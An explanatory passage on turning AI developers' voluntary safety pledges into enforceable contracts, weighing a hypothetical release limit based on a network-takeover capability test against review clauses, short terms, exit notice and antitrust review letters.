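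The companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge their plan. Alder, Birch and Cedar could make clause 2 take effect only when they receive a favourable letter. This would lower the risk of a federal case, but the letter wouldn't bind customers or state attorneys general, and the companies would have no binding limit on release while they waited. They should at least state in the pledge that the testing duties survive if a court strikes out that limit.

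### Would binding terms make pledges weaker?

A company that expects a court to enforce its pledge words it more carefully. It may also refuse to sign, as Meta did with the European code. If Birch's lawyers had insisted on a limit of 60 networks out of 100, the contract would have been just as enforceable but much less useful. Companies might also stop publishing ambitious goals in case a claimant uses them in court.

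Developers can reduce this problem by keeping a broad voluntary pledge and signing a separate contract about one or two dangers. Most of their promises would remain unenforceable, but the developers would have less reason to weaken them.

Early thresholds may also be wrong, as Anthropic suggests by repeatedly revising its own. Suppose a developer outside the contract releases a free model in August 2027 that takes control of 30 of the test networks. Clause 2 would then keep Birch's safer model from customers while criminals used the free one. If a threshold is too lenient, a company can tell customers and juries that it met the agreed standard.

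A review clause could let the experts reconsider the limit every six months, or sooner if an outsider's model exceeds it. But companies would lobby for a looser limit at each review, and none of them could be sure that a model it spent a year training would be lawful to release. If a change required every company's consent, any one of them could block it.

A short contract binds companies to any mistake in it for less time, so they may accept stricter limits. But the other parties lose protection just as models become more capable. Birch could finish a dangerous model in January 2029 and release it on 1 March, the day after the contract ends. The drafters could extend the limit to any model whose training began during the contract, though Birch might then delay training until it has ended.

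The right to leave weakens the contract further. Any of the three companies can escape the limit by giving six months' notice, so clause 2 never guarantees more than a six-month delay. Longer notice would protect the public better, but Birch might then have refused to sign.
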